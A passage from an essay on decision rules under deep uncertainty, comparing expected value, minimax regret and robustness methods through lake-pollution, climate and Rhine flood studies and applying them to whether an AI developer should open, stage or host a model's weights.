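The town can monitor the lake and cut its pollution, but this doesn't help if the threshold is 0.3. With the exercise's values, the best-guess strategy raises average phosphorus from 0.125 to 0.435 in the first year. Even if the town then stopped polluting altogether, the cloudy lake would settle at about 0.44, still above the threshold. Similarly, if publishing a model's weights was a mistake, the developer finds out when it can no longer undo the release.

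Lempert and Collins compared expected utility and the precautionary principle with three versions of robustness: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, doing acceptably well in many futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. They concluded that robust strategies may be preferable when uncertainty is deep enough and the list of options is rich enough. The second condition matters for releases because decision-makers can't choose a staged release under any rule unless someone has proposed it.

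A supporter of expected value could also use the lake example in reply. In the course's version, the town should use the best-guess strategy only if it is at least 97% sure of its assessment. That figure comes from an expected value calculation, which assigns one probability to the assessment being right and another to the threshold being low. The example is a strong warning against treating one assessment as certain, but a town that allowed for its own error could have chosen the cautious strategy by expected value.

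*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) tests the rules when the decision-maker has to estimate probabilities from samples. It compares decisions that treat the estimates as exact with robust ones that allow for error to different degrees, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages 100 simulated runs for each setting. Robust decisions improved the worst case, but treating the estimates as exact did better for some true probabilities and moved up the ranking under other measures of performance. Minimum performance was highest at a setting of 0.36 and fell with more caution.

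McInerney and colleagues compared three decision rules in a model of the world economy and climate in which warming might shut down a major Atlantic current. The rules were expected utility, the confidence-weighted rule, and "safety first", which maximises expected utility only among policies that keep the worst cases above a set limit. Both alternatives to expected utility could lead to larger early cuts in emissions. They also gave better information a higher economic value, which suggests that a developer who cares most about avoiding disaster should spend more on testing.

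They also found that looking only at the worst case gave an answer that depended heavily on how many futures they sampled, because they kept finding worse ones as they sampled more. They instead used the average of the worst few per cent, a measure that financial firms also use. They deliberately did not say which rule is best, because they consider that a value judgement for the decision-maker.

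The winner of these comparisons can depend on the scoring standard. Expected value will do best on average if its probabilities are right, while a rule designed to limit losses will usually look better in the worst case. The simulations show the trade-off each rule makes between average and worst-case results, but they can't show how often real planners' probabilities are badly wrong.

### Comparisons between robustness methods

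Other studies compare robustness methods with one another. In 2012, Hall and colleagues applied RDM and info-gap to greenhouse gas emissions, with an uncertain threshold in the climate system and a chance to learn about it over time. Both methods represent uncertainty with many plausible futures and look for policies whose performance varies as little as possible across them, according to the abstract quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) describes the two methods' results as fairly similar but not identical.

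However, the methods do not generally agree. Kwakkel and colleagues also describe a comparison by Matrosov and others in which RDM and economic optimisation gave quite different results. Roach and others found that info-gap and robust optimisation produced substantially different plans.

Kwakkel and colleagues then ran their own comparison on the Waas, an imaginary stretch of the Rhine delta, with 20 possible measures against flooding. In the RDM analysis, they first simulated 5,000 futures without any new measures. Flood damage exceeded €50 billion over a century in 972 of them, and severe climate change combined with urban growth accounted for 91% of these failures. They then tested and improved 14 policies in 70,000 runs. For the pathways, they used an optimisation algorithm that tried 1,000 sequences of measures in 200 futures each, or 200,000 runs.

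| | Robust decision making | Adaptive pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Policies tested | 14 | 1,000 |
| Result | One adaptive plan | 11 pathways |
| Signpost | Days of low river flow, averaged over 30 years | Flood losses in the past five years |
| Main strength | Explains when a policy fails | Searches many more options |

Only one measure, raising the dikes to withstand a once-in-a-thousand-years flow, appeared in both sets of solutions. Yet when the researchers scored the RDM plan on the same criteria as the pathways, no pathway did better on every criterion. Two teams could therefore apply respectable robustness methods to the same river, with the same model, and recommend different plans.

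The analysts' choices also affected the results. After the first round, they lowered the damage threshold for failure from €50 billion to €10 billion. They had not started with the stricter limit mainly because it would have produced too many overlapping failures for their algorithm to describe. Kwakkel and colleagues acknowledge that RDM gives no direct guidance on many such choices. A company using RDM for a release decision could make them in its own favour.

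### Experiments with people

Testing the process claim requires experiments with people as well as simulations. In 2017 Gong and colleagues gave participants a fisheries management problem with several goals and many possible strategies. Participants who received scenarios chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty more often than those who received forecasts, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

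The experiment is evidence that the way analysts present uncertainty changes what people choose. It could not establish whether robustness was the right goal, so it cannot settle whether those choices were better. Study participants also lack the conflicting interests of a software company, a hospital and a regulator.

In the published version of *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out that Gong's experiment and a similar study by Parker and colleagues measure how people use and perceive the tools today, not long-run outcomes. The methods are new, and the results of many of the decisions won't be known for decades. Failures of traditional forecasting don't show that robustness methods decide better, because they would support any alternative equally well. No later trial appears to have assigned real decision-makers to one method or the other and followed the results. AI releases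 could produce such evidence sooner than dike projects do, since a developer learns within months whether its trial found the important flaws and whether defenders finished their repairs.

### Where the methods disagree about a release

In the release example, minimax regret favours staging, and so does expected value for any *p* between 1.3% and about 45%. For most of the probabilities people argue about, the developer therefore doesn't need to decide which method is right. But both methods use the same scores, including the optimistic −60 for staging when harm is severe, so an error in those scores could affect both results.

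The next table shows what happens if the trial misses some dangerous models. A trial that catches the danger still scores −60, and one that misses it scores −1000.

| Dangerous models missed | Minimax regret | Expected value, *p* = 2% | Expected value, *p* = 10% |
|---:|---|---|---|
| None | Staged | Staged | Staged |
| 10% | Hosted only | Staged | Staged |
| 40% | Hosted only | Open now | Hosted only |

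A bad trial can shift the methods' choices in opposite directions. If the trial misses 40% of dangerous models, a developer using minimax regret keeps the model hosted, while one who uses expected value and believes *p* is 2% skips the trial because it adds too little protection, and opens the weights immediately.

The best response to this disagreement is to improve the trial. Suppose the developer can reduce the trial's miss rate from 40% to 10%. Someone who believes *p* is 2% gains almost 5 points by switching from opening now to staging, and someone who believes it is 10% gains about 16 by switching from hosted access to staging. Both should support better testing if it loses them fewer points than they would gain, and both would then choose a staged release.

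With 10% missed, minimax regret still favours hosted access, but hosted access has a higher expected value than staging only if *p* is above about 20%. The developer should ask whether anyone can give a credible reason for a probability that high. If nobody can, it makes little sense to give up most of the model's benefits merely because severe harm is one of the futures listed.

The methods also disagree when there is good evidence that *p* is below 1.3%. A small model that is weaker than dozens of models already available might have a *p* of 0.1% or less. A developer using minimax regret would still stage the release, because the rule ignores probabilities. Expected value is the better guide here, particularly for a developer that releases many such models, because the losses from unnecessary caution would recur with each release.

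If the credible range for *p* runs from well below 1.3% to well above it, the developer should compare the two possible mistakes. Staging unnecessarily loses 12.5 points on average, while opening wrongly loses 940 if the trial works. A developer that can't defend a probability below 1.3% should therefore stage the release. It can explain the decision as accepting a small loss to guard against a much larger one, without claiming to know *p*.

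If closed models might entrench a company or government, choosing hosted access as insurance could itself lead to a large loss. People may disagree about how likely that loss is and how bad it would be. Neither robustness methods nor expected value can settle a conflict of values, but the developer can show each side which assumptions would change the choice. A public body that answers to both sides should make the final decision where the law gives it that power.
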